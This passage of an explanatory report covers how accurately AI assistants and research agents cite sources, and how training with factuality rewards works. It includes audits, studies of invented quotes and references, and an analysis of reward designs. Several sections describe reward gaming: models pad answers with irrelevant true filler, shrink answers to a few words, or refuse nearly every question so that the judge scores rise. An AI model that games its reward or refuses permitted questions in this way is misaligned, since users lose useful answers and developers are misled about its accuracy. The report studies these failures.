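| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

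For the eleven proprietary models, the share of citations whose page supported the facts ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who checks whether a few links open, or skims the pages for relevance, would therefore learn little about the report's accuracy.

For two models, the researchers also varied the maximum number of tool calls (the agent's searches and other actions). The next table shows the share of citations whose page supported the facts.

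| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages at every setting. Onweller and colleagues interpret the drop as information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine is more likely to confuse their contents.

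### How far to trust those figures

In this study, by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, the program checks each sentence against one cited page at a time. If a sentence combines facts from two pages, neither page supports all of it, so both citations can fail. Liu and colleagues would have counted both as good. An agent that reads more pages probably writes more such sentences, so its score could fall even if its reports were just as well supported.

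The scores may also be lower because the program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often cite this way, but some of those sentences may be the model's own conclusions, which no single page would contain.

It is also unclear how much of each page the judge received. For the relevance check, Onweller and colleagues cut the page text to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They give no limit for the fact check, but their published algorithm passes the same stored text to both checks. If the cut applied to both, the judge would have rejected any fact that appeared only further down the page. That could be a lot of facts, since the web pages FaStfact downloaded averaged about 7,000 words. This could lower all the scores, but it wouldn't by itself explain why they fell as the agents searched more.

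The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. This matters because the judge's errors can make the measured score very different from the true rate. Using the error rates implied by Leung and colleagues' benchmark, a measured score of 47.7% would correspond to a true rate of about 50% if the judge were GPT-5.4-mini, and about 86% if it were Gemini 3.1 Pro.

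The samples may also be small. The paper mentions 130 questions, but the published shares of questions that produced a cited report are all multiples of one thirtieth. Those shares could not all come from 130 questions per model, so each model may have answered only 30. The tables for the search-depth test don't include counts, but GPT-5.4's 78.6% with two tool calls matches 11 supported citations out of 14, and Claude's 80.0% could come from as few as 4 out of 5.

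For 11 out of 14, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 92%. Even the lower end is far above 16.7%, so GPT-5.4's decline is probably real under these scoring rules, but its size is much less certain. In the main test, where the proprietary models made 73 to 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than any of its scores in the depth test with a limit of 10 or more. Claude's smaller decline could be due to chance if its first score came from only a few citations.

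The test also used the researchers' own agent, whose instructions required citations in a set format and a minimum amount of searching. A company's research product might search or cite differently, even with the same model.

### Quotes in news answers

Public broadcasters have checked whether quotations in AI answers are exact. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries rate 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question was about current news and asked the assistant to use the participating broadcaster's reporting where possible.

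The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. These included claims that the cited source didn't support and answers with no sources.

Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quote, 12% had significant errors in their quotes. Gemini had the highest rate, at 20%, and Copilot the lowest, at 4%. ChatGPT and Perplexity must have had a combined rate of about 10%. An answer can contain several quotes, so the share of individual quotes with errors may be lower.

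Some answers contained more than one false quote. When a BBC journalist asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer included statements, attributed to the city council and the Unite union, that appeared in none of the cited articles. It also altered a real quote from the union's leader, changing "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The two versions mean nearly the same thing, so a judge that checks only whether the source supports the answer might accept the altered quote.

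The answers date from May and June 2025. This appears to be the broadcasters' latest round, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cites it in covering the EBU's campaign for stricter rules on AI companies. That campaign gives the broadcasters an interest in the results, and their journalists decided which problems counted as significant. Others can more easily check whether a quote matches its source than check a rating of whether an answer gives enough context.

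### A book with invented quotes

Invented quotes also reach print. In May 2026, a New York Times investigation found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's new book about AI. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and had disclosed this in the acknowledgements. The Miami Herald republished the investigation as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*.

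The book attributed a long remark about AI to the journalist Kara Swisher, who told the newspaper that she "never said that". It also attributed two sentences to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who said that they weren't in her book and were also wrong.

The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised only the first half of a quote attributed to him, though he said the ideas in the second half agreed with his work. The support judge might therefore accept the invented half as a fair summary of his views, while a verbatim check would reject it.

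The table compares errors from the broadcasters' study and the book, assuming that the checker has the full text of the named source.

| Error | Example | Would a verbatim check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quote | Perplexity made up a statement by Birmingham City Council. | Yes |
| Altered quote | Perplexity changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". | Yes |
| Half real, half invented | The book added words that McIntyre had not used to words that he had. | Yes, if it searches for both halves |
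| Real quote, wrong source | The book attributed a remark by Meredith Broussard to one of her books. She had made it in a radio interview. | Yes, if it searches only the named book |
| Real quote, wrong speaker | ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although the cited article named the minister. | No |

The checker can catch the last error only if the claim names the speaker ("Zelensky called the deal balanced and fair") and the judge is given enough of the article to identify who was talking.

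In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) later put the number of quotes that did not hold up at 26. The book had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editing caught obvious errors, such as dead links, false document identifiers and quotes with no source, but missed some that read smoothly.

He also says that AI "fixed" some quotes while he and his editors were revising the book. If so, a check on the first draft would have missed those changes. A publisher would need to run the verbatim check on the final text.

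### References that do not exist

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is even easier to detect than a false quote, because the checker only has to look up the title. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. They searched two scholarly databases, used a language model to set aside non-academic sources and repair garbled titles, and then searched Google Scholar.

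A missing title doesn't prove that a model invented the reference, because authors made mistakes and databases had gaps long before chatbots. The researchers therefore used the rate of missing titles before language models spread as a baseline and counted only the excess. The rate was stable until late 2022 and then rose. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% to 0.39% of references in three of the collections and 1.91% in SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities.

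Extending the trend to the end of the year gives an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. The true number may be higher, because the method misses invented references whose titles match real works. The method doesn't measure how often real papers are cited for things they don't contain.

Part of the increase could have another cause, such as new journals that the databases don't yet cover. But papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more missing references, which supports the researchers' explanation.

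The invented references are spread thinly over many papers, so spot checks are likely to miss them. If 2 of a paper's 50 references are invented and a reviewer looks up 5 at random, the reviewer has an 81% chance of missing both. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references in papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv pass its moderation. They also found that 85.3% of the invented references in biology preprints remained in the versions that journals later published. A program that looks up every title would catch far more than reviewers do, but someone would have to sort out its false alarms.

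### Why benchmarks report fewer errors

AI laboratories also count errors claim by claim, and their rates can be far lower. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's tests, for an error rate of around 1% without web search on LongFact, the question set Google published with SAFE. But on the research questions in Fan and colleagues' own test, GPT-5 Thinking failed on 87.3% of its claims without search.

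One reason for this gap is the choice of questions. LongFact's questions are about subjects that many websites cover and that models learn well in training. Fan and colleagues based half of their research questions on papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

The two tests also count different things as errors. SAFE accepts a claim if it finds support anywhere on the web. Fan and colleagues also check the work that the answer cites, so a true claim attributed to the wrong paper can fail. SAFE is more useful for checking whether a statement is true, but readers who plan to rely on the citation need the test by Fan and colleagues.

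Laboratory experiments on quotation also make the task easier by supplying the source, as the test on medical guidelines did. An assistant searching the open web may never find the right passage, or may find it behind a paywall. An auditor may also count a correct citation as a failure because the page is behind a paywall or has changed since the assistant read it.

Audits that count whole answers report higher error rates than those that count claims, because one wrong claim is enough for an answer to fail. The broadcasters' 45% is a share of whole answers and covers many types of problem, so it shouldn't be compared with OpenAI's 1%.

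### What an audit cannot explain

An auditor sees the sentence and the cited page but usually not how the assistant connected them. The assistant may have retrieved the wrong page, misread the right one, or written the sentence from memory and added a plausible link. All three can produce the same unsupported citation. Better search would help with the first, but the other two require changing how the model uses what it finds.

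The cause of the decline with more tool calls is hard to identify because raising the limit can change how many pages an agent reads, how long its report is and how many sources it combines in a sentence. To test for information overload, a researcher could give a model the same few useful pages each time, add a growing number of irrelevant ones, and ask for a report of fixed length. If support still fell when the judge considered all of a sentence's citations together, overload would be a much better explanation.

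Comparisons over time have a similar problem. In the BBC's own part of the broadcasters' study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. But the first round used paid or business versions of three of the four assistants, while the second used free versions of all four. The questions and some of the definitions also changed. The assistants probably did improve, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from better models.

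## Training models with a reward for supported claims

A developer can also use a claim checker to train a model. The checker scores many of the model's answers, and a training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the methods below, the model answers from memory and the checker looks for evidence afterwards, so the model doesn't have to supply quotes. The main risk is reward gaming, in which the model learns to raise its score without becoming more accurate, for example by saying very little or by adding safe facts that nobody asked for.

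### From preference pairs to online training

FactTune, an early method from 2023, has a model write several answers to the same question and uses FActScore to rate them. A program then pairs a higher-rated answer (the "chosen" one) with a lower-rated one (the "rejected" one). Training on these pairs uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, which minimises

L = −log σ(β[ρ(chosen) − ρ(rejected)])

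Here ρ is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

FLAME, from 2024, ranks answers by claim precision only if the instruction asks for facts, and ranks other answers by how well they follow the instruction. It also changes the supervised training before DPO by having the model imitate its own answers to factual questions, because imitating other people's answers can teach it to state things it doesn't know. According to the published scores that Amatya and colleagues list, ordinary DPO lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's FActScore on biographies from 44.7 to 42.3, while FLAME reached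 47.9. FLAME's supervised stage alone had scored 49.5, so its factual version of DPO also lowered precision.

Preference pairs stay fixed during training, so they resemble the model's answers less and less as the model changes. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely. Any habit that regularly earns a slightly higher reward will therefore become more common, whether or not the developer wanted it.

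### Why precision alone favours short answers

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right about the year the Eldry footbridge opened, 80% about its length and 50% about the repair bill. If it states all three, its expected precision is 75%. If it states only the year, its expected precision is 95%. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if that claim is more likely to be right than the existing claims are on average, so the model maximizes expected precision by stating only the fact it is most likely to get right.

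In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the average truthfulness of its claims as the only factual reward. Its FActScore rose from 46.8% to 69.6%, but its recall on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. GPT-4.1 rated its answers better than the original model's in only 37% of comparisons on one question set and 15% on another. But recall didn't fall on those two sets, so the incentive to say less doesn't affect every kind of question equally.

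### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Researchers at Meta tried to remove this incentive in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which first appeared in 2025 and then at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Amatya and colleagues call the method FactGRPO. VeriScore counts an answer's claims (T) and supported claims (S), and the reward is

r = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μB

The detail term, λ log(1 + S), grows with the number of supported claims, but each additional claim adds less. B is 1 if a judge model picks the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

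The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also slightly favours longer answers. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.50, while one with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91.

The researchers added the relevance term because of a failure they saw in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration lawyer and that it had few details about him, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

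They tested different combinations of the terms on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
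| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. Because its reward had no relevance term, it had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at claim scores would have chosen this model.

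The precision term alone did not shorten answers in this experiment, although the researchers report that optimising only for factuality did so elsewhere in their work. The main published model uses precision and relevance with no detail term. Supervised training had already raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, so reinforcement learning accounts for about 12 points of the 23-point gain. DPO after the same supervised stage reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%, so the main benefit of the online method was that it kept answers useful.

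### What filler claims are worth

A filler claim is a true, supported claim that doesn't address the question. If 8 of an answer's 10 claims are supported, the precision term, which divides supported claims by total claims plus one, is 8/11, or 0.727. Adding ten filler claims raises it to 18/21, or 0.857, though the two errors remain. Correcting both errors instead would raise it to 10/11, or 0.909. Adding 22 filler claims would raise it just as much, and a model can write those without knowing anything about the subject.

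The general rule follows from the formula. If a new claim has probability p of passing the checker, it raises the expected precision term when

(S + p)/(T + 2) > S/(T + 1), which simplifies to p > S/(T + 1)

A claim is worth adding if its probability of passing is higher than the current value of the precision term, and this is nearly always true of platitudes.

The relevance term can offset this, but it adds at most 0.1. In the example, a focused answer with the full bonus scores 0.827, while the padded answer scores 0.857 without it. Padding raises the score less when an answer is long and mostly correct. With 29 supported claims out of 40, roughly the published model's average, ten filler claims add only 0.057, which is less than the answer would lose without the bonus. With 10 supported claims out of 25, they add 0.171. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest on obscure subjects,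 where fewer of the model's claims are supported.

One of Amatya and colleagues' examples fits this pattern. They asked a model trained without the relevance term for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. The precision term for this answer was 0.93.

### Five methods on one small model

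In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for training factual models. They first tried to repeat each method in its original setting. The table shows one main result for each.

| Method | What training favours | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Higher claim precision | Win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
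| FactAlign | Answers and sentences with better claim scores | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, then refusals | Accuracy on SimpleQA | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Supported, relevant claims | Precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Correct short answers and suitable refusals | Average gain in precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

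No method reproduced in full, but parts of several did. FLAME still improved factuality, but its win rate was lower, which people who want helpful answers would notice. FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, but the retrained version did worse than the model it started from. The retraining used a smaller model and left out the general-purpose data that the original method mixes in.

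KnowRL's accuracy on SimpleQA rose only because the calculation leaves out refusals. On 500 questions, the released model refused 93.0%, up from 10.2% before training, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted still rose, from 2.0% (nine of 449) to 5.7% (two of 35).

KnowRL's reward encourages refusals. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points, which is less than the 1 point for refusing whenever p is below two thirds. Four of the five training runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the time. The fifth run combined the recommended supervised stage with the published learning rate, and its model refused only 0.2% of the time, so the training settings can matter more than the incentive.

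Next, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with all five methods and tested the resulting models on the same questions. The table covers 490 biographies, checked with VeriScore. For the last column, another model removed irrelevant claims before the calculation.

| Model | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
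| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

None of the methods produced a substantial gain. FactGRPO's improvement from 0.325 to 0.342 was statistically significant with a target K of 20 but not with 23. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's accuracy was 23.1% and FAITH's was 17.0%, compared with 41.6% for the untrained model. Nearly all of each drop in accuracy occurred during supervised training, before any reinforcement learning.

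FAITH has the highest precision in the table because its biographies average only 3 words, down from 274. The average had already fallen to 3 after supervised training on short answers to quiz-style questions, so gaming the precision score did not cause the drop. The reward training that followed did not encourage longer biographies.

Filler claims appeared in about two fifths of the long answers, and answers with more of them earned a higher FactGRPO reward. But the relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims per biography before FactGRPO training and 1.1 after. On general questions, the average rose only from 4.0 to 4.4. The experiment therefore shows that the reward favors filler, but not that this training run taught the model to produce much more of it. Human annotators also confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels they checked, so the true amount of filler may be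 lower. Meta's own test of the reward terms is better evidence of reward gaming, because the claim scores rose while the win rate fell.

The reproduction can't rule out the published gains. On the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained small adapters, which are sets of added weights, instead of changing the whole model. They trained each method once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and its reward hardly rose. They also had to omit FAITH's final stage, which corrects answers using retrieved documents. Their results do show that a developer with a modest budget shouldn't expect the published improvements.

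### Designs that make gaming harder

Giving no partial credit is one way to stop filler from raising the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give an answer 1 point if a judge finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The judge reads the whole answer without splitting it into claims. An answer with two errors that the documents contradict should get 0, even if the model adds ten true filler claims.

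However, this binary reward gives a model an even stronger reason to say little. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the documents, an answer with 10 claims earns the point 60% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. An answer that makes no claims always earns it. Chen and colleagues counter this with a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

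E[r] − β · KL

where E[r] is the expected reward and KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities differ from the original's. In one experiment with a low β, the model still gamed the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and raising β prevented this.

In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B did well even with the same low β. The binary reward lowered its share of incorrect claims from 61.9% to 37.5% on average over two sets of questions. A VeriScore reward lowered it almost as far, to 40.6%, but reduced the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the binary reward. In biographies, the binary reward reduced the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 but barely changed the number of correct ones (8.8 to 8.6), so the claims the model dropped were mostly incorrect.

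Chen and colleagues also tested rewards between these two. When they rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model learned to write true but less relevant statements. When they used a factuality rating from 0 to 10, it learned to write in a style that the judge rated highly. The binary reward avoids both problems, but an invented detail about an obscure person still gets the full reward if no retrieved document contradicts it. A checker that requires support would reject that detail.

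Li and colleagues instead reward the model for including specific facts. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times, and a checker compares the claims in those answers with Wikipedia. A program then removes duplicates and unimportant points from the supported claims, leaving a checklist of about 11 facts per question. During training, the model earns reward for the share of the checklist it covers and for not contradicting it. A separate model estimates the truthfulness of every claim, including those that aren't on the checklist.

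This design penalises very short answers, because a one-sentence answer misses most of the checklist. It also reduces the incentive to add filler, but does not remove it. If an answer covers 8 of 10 checklist facts, adding filler does not change that share. But it might raise the average truthfulness of the answer's claims from 0.8 to 0.9, which would add 0.05 to the reward at the weight Li and colleagues chose. Their penalty for long answers limits this gain.

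With both truthfulness and checklist rewards, the 14-billion-parameter model's FActScore rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, less than the 69.6% it reached with truthfulness as the only factual reward. But its recall on LongWiki rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.681, whereas the truthfulness reward alone had cut it to 0.369. The checklist rewards alone slightly lowered precision on LongWiki, so the model needed both kinds of reward.

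A simpler reward did nearly as well in some tests. Li and colleagues started from a model that had already been through supervised training and compared their method with a reward that combined FActScore and the number of claims. The F1 scores for their method and the simpler reward, respectively, were 0.692 and 0.685 on LongFact, 0.242 and 0.247 on a harder set called Factory, and 0.651 and 0.610 on LongWiki. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rewarding detail, and only some from the checklist.

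An example answer about the lawyer Amal Clooney shows what such a score can miss. After training, the model corrected her date of birth and the law school where she took her second degree. The answer also became several times longer, partly because the model added general remarks, such as a statement that her work continues to inspire other lawyers. A claim extractor would skip many of these remarks as unverifiable, so they would not affect precision, but someone would still have to read them.

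A model can also learn from claim scores without a reward. In *Only Say What You Know*, VeriScore checks each step of a model's reasoning, and a program labels the step reliable if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the model's answer, keeping what rests on reliable steps and removing or softening the rest. The model learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answers. It has no score to maximise during this stage, and GPT-5 is instructed not to add new information, so the training examples shouldn't teach the model to add filler.

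For Qwen3-8B, average precision over five sets of questions rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, while recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, precision rose from 62.9% to 70.4% and recall from 67.7% to 79.0%. The full method, which adds a stage of learning from a larger model, shortened Qwen3-8B's answers by 63%. Recall at K probably understates how much such cuts remove, because an answer that drops from 40 supported claims to 25 still gets full recall if K is 20.

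### Results under other judges

The main concern with all these gains is that a model may have learned what its judge accepts. Judges make mistakes, and training makes the mistakes that earn reward more common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studied this problem using rewards based on lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. These criteria are similar to claims in that a judge accepts or rejects each one.

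These experiments, published in 2026, compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, but the panel's scores for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger judge reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A judge's error rate measured before training can therefore be lower than its error rate on the trained model's answers.

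The studies of claim rewards differ in how well they guard against this. Chen and colleagues have the most independent evaluation, because Qwen3-32B read whole answers during training, while GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it extracted and checked separate claims afterwards. The Meta researchers used different models for training and testing but followed VeriScore's procedure in both. Li and colleagues used the same Qwen2.5-72B model to label their training claims and score the final answers. *Only Say What You Know* used VeriScore for both the training labels and the final scores, and used GPT-5 both to rewrite the training answers and to judge the results.

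Reruns by other groups are a harder test of these rewards. *Only Say What You Know* trained models with the binary reward and the VeriScore reward to compare them with its own method. The table shows Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies before and after training.

| Reward | Chen and colleagues | *Only Say What You Know* |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.8% to 54.2% | 30.7% to 29.6% |
| VeriScore | 23.8% to 48.3% | 30.7% to 29.7% |

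The two groups started from the same model and asked the same kind of question, yet one found large gains and the other found none. A stricter judge probably doesn't fully explain this, since the second group's judge gave the untrained model a higher score. The training probably differed more. Chen and colleagues used real conversations with chatbots, while the other group used questions from Reddit and may have spent less effort tuning methods it wanted to beat.

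On Llama 3.1 8B, the same reruns raised the overall F1 score from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. The gain came from recall, and precision hardly changed, so the models gave more supported facts but had about the same error rate. Meta's published gain for this model was mainly in precision.

None of these studies had people compare the factual accuracy of answers before and after training. The Meta researchers say human checking is too expensive, at an estimated $4 per answer. At that price, checking 200 answers from each of two models would cost $1,600, a small sum for a project that trained its model on 40 Nvidia H100 processors.

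## Training models with a reward for citations and quotes

In the training methods above, the checker looked for the evidence. A developer can instead require the model to supply citations or quotes, and reward it when these support its claims. Readers then get evidence they can check. But because the model supplies both the claims and the evidence, it can raise its reward by finding better evidence or by making claims that are easier to support.

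### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, followed OpenAI's WebGPT as an early experiment in training a model to back up its answers with exact quotes. The model writes its answer first, then the title of a document, then a quote from it. In terms of probability,

P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents)

so the model picks a quote to fit an answer it has already written. Because the software can restrict the quote to words in the source, training mainly had to improve the choice of answer and passage.

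Menick and colleagues started from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. They prompted it to write tens of thousands of answers with quotes, had people pick the good ones, and trained it on about 5,000 of these. Raters then compared pairs of answers and chose the one they preferred. They also marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply to the question and "supported" if the quote convinced them that the whole answer was true.

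A smaller model, called the reward model, learned to predict these preferences from 33,242 comparisons. The researchers built more than a sixth of the comparisons from a fact-checking dataset. Some of these compared an answer that had a genuine supporting quote with the same answer quoting random sentences, to make the reward model better at judging whether a quote supports an answer.

In reranking, GopherCite writes up to 64 answers to a question and shows only the one with the highest score from the reward model. In reinforcement learning, that score is the reward for training GopherCite. The table shows the share of answers that raters marked both plausible and supported. The short questions are 115 Google searches, and the others are 121 posts from a Reddit forum asking for explanations.

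| Method | Short questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised training, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reranking alone improved the results about twice as much as reinforcement learning alone on explanations, and nearly three times as much on short questions. Combining them helped on explanations, but on short questions it did 5 points worse than reranking alone. That gap is only six questions and could be due to chance. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, which left reranking with less to choose from. They also trained on four explanation questions for every short one.

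One result looks like an early case of reward gaming. When the task was to explain something, raters found the top-ranked answer plausible less often as the reinforcement-learning model wrote more answers for reranking. The reward model evidently gave high scores to some answers that people thought unreasonable, and a larger pool contained more of them.

The system can also use the score to decide which questions to decline. When it answered "I don't know" to about 30% of questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on short questions and from 67% to 80% on explanations. For every 100 short questions, a user would see about 7 bad answers instead of 20, but 63 good ones instead of 80. For every 100 explanations, bad answers would fall from about 33 to 14 and good ones from 67 to 56.

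The quote strongly affected the raters' judgments. They passed 83.5% of correct answers to the short questions when the researchers attached paragraphs chosen by human annotators, but only 51.3% when the researchers replaced those paragraphs with the Wikipedia sentence with the most similar wording.

### Rewarding copied text

A program can reward quoting without any judge. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to reproduce Wikipedia text that they remember from their initial training. The models don't search for documents or name a source. The method, called Quote-Tuning, scores an answer by the share of its 25-character strings that appear somewhere in Wikipedia:

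QUIP = (25-character strings found in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character strings in the answer)

The model writes several answers to each question. A program pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length, and direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. Matching the lengths stops the model from simply learning to write longer answers.

For Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, the average score on Google search questions rose from 34.9% to 54.5%, while answers stayed about the same length. Before training, the model answered that LeBron James had won the most Most Valuable Player awards in American basketball. Afterwards it correctly answered, largely in Wikipedia's words, that Kareem Abdul-Jabbar had won the most, with six. The paper also reports better results on TruthfulQA, so copying from a good source seems to make models somewhat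 more accurate.

A model can still quote more without supporting its claims better. Suppose Wikipedia said that the Eldry footbridge opened in 1913, and a model wrote, "The Eldry footbridge opened to the public in 1931." The 28-character string "opened to the public in 1931" would count as quoted if it appeared in an article about a museum, because the score doesn't measure whether the matching words are about the same bridge. An accurate answer in the model's own words would also score lower.

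Copying a whole sentence is safer because the subject and the date come from the same passage. A checker could find the article behind each long match and pass it to a support judge, but Quote-Tuning's score doesn't include that step.

### A reward for each cited claim

More recent work applies such rewards to research agents. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters, mainly using a reward based on a rubric, which lists the points a good answer to that particular question should contain. It also added a citation reward, which *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapted for an agent of the same size.

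A judge model gives each claim two scores. Recall, r, is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Precision, p, is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 otherwise. If a claim has no citation, p is 1, and r is 0 if the judge thinks the claim needs one and 1 if not. The claim's score is the harmonic mean F = 2rp/(r + p), and the citation reward is

R = 0.6 × (average F) + 0.4 × (format score)

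DR Tulu's format score is the share of citations that point to text the agent retrieved. DeepRubric's version also rises with the number of different sources, up to six, and with how evenly the citations are spread through the answer. DeepRubric's total reward weights the rubric at 0.5, citations at 0.2, output format at 0.2 and searching at 0.1.

Suppose an answer has ten claims. Six have full support and score 1 each, two have partial support from relevant sources and score 0.667 each, one is a fact without a citation and scores 0, and one is a linking sentence that doesn't need a citation and scores 1. The average is 0.833. With a perfect format score, the citation reward is 0.90.

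In DR Tulu, an answer still gets 0.4 if every claim has a genuine but irrelevant citation. Linking sentences get full marks, so adding ten more to the example would raise the citation reward to 0.95. But this adds only 0.01 to DeepRubric's total, while missing one of seven equally weighted rubric points lowers it by 0.07. The rubric therefore discourages padding, unless the model can pad without leaving out a rubric point.

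DeepRubric's judge prompt is also loose. It counts a claim as fully supported if "most" of its information comes from the source and the two texts are "almost identical". The first condition could accept Claude Opus 5's aspirin claim, which added a starting week to an otherwise accurate summary. The second condition favours copying a source over explaining it.

### A reward for a chain of evidence

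Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, published in January, introduced a reward called CaRR for questions that take several steps to answer. An invented example is "Who designed the footbridge in the town where the author of *The Salt Road* was born?" Before training, a model splits the question into statements with blanks:

- Author A wrote *The Salt Road*.
- Author A was born in town B.
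- Engineer C designed the footbridge in town B.

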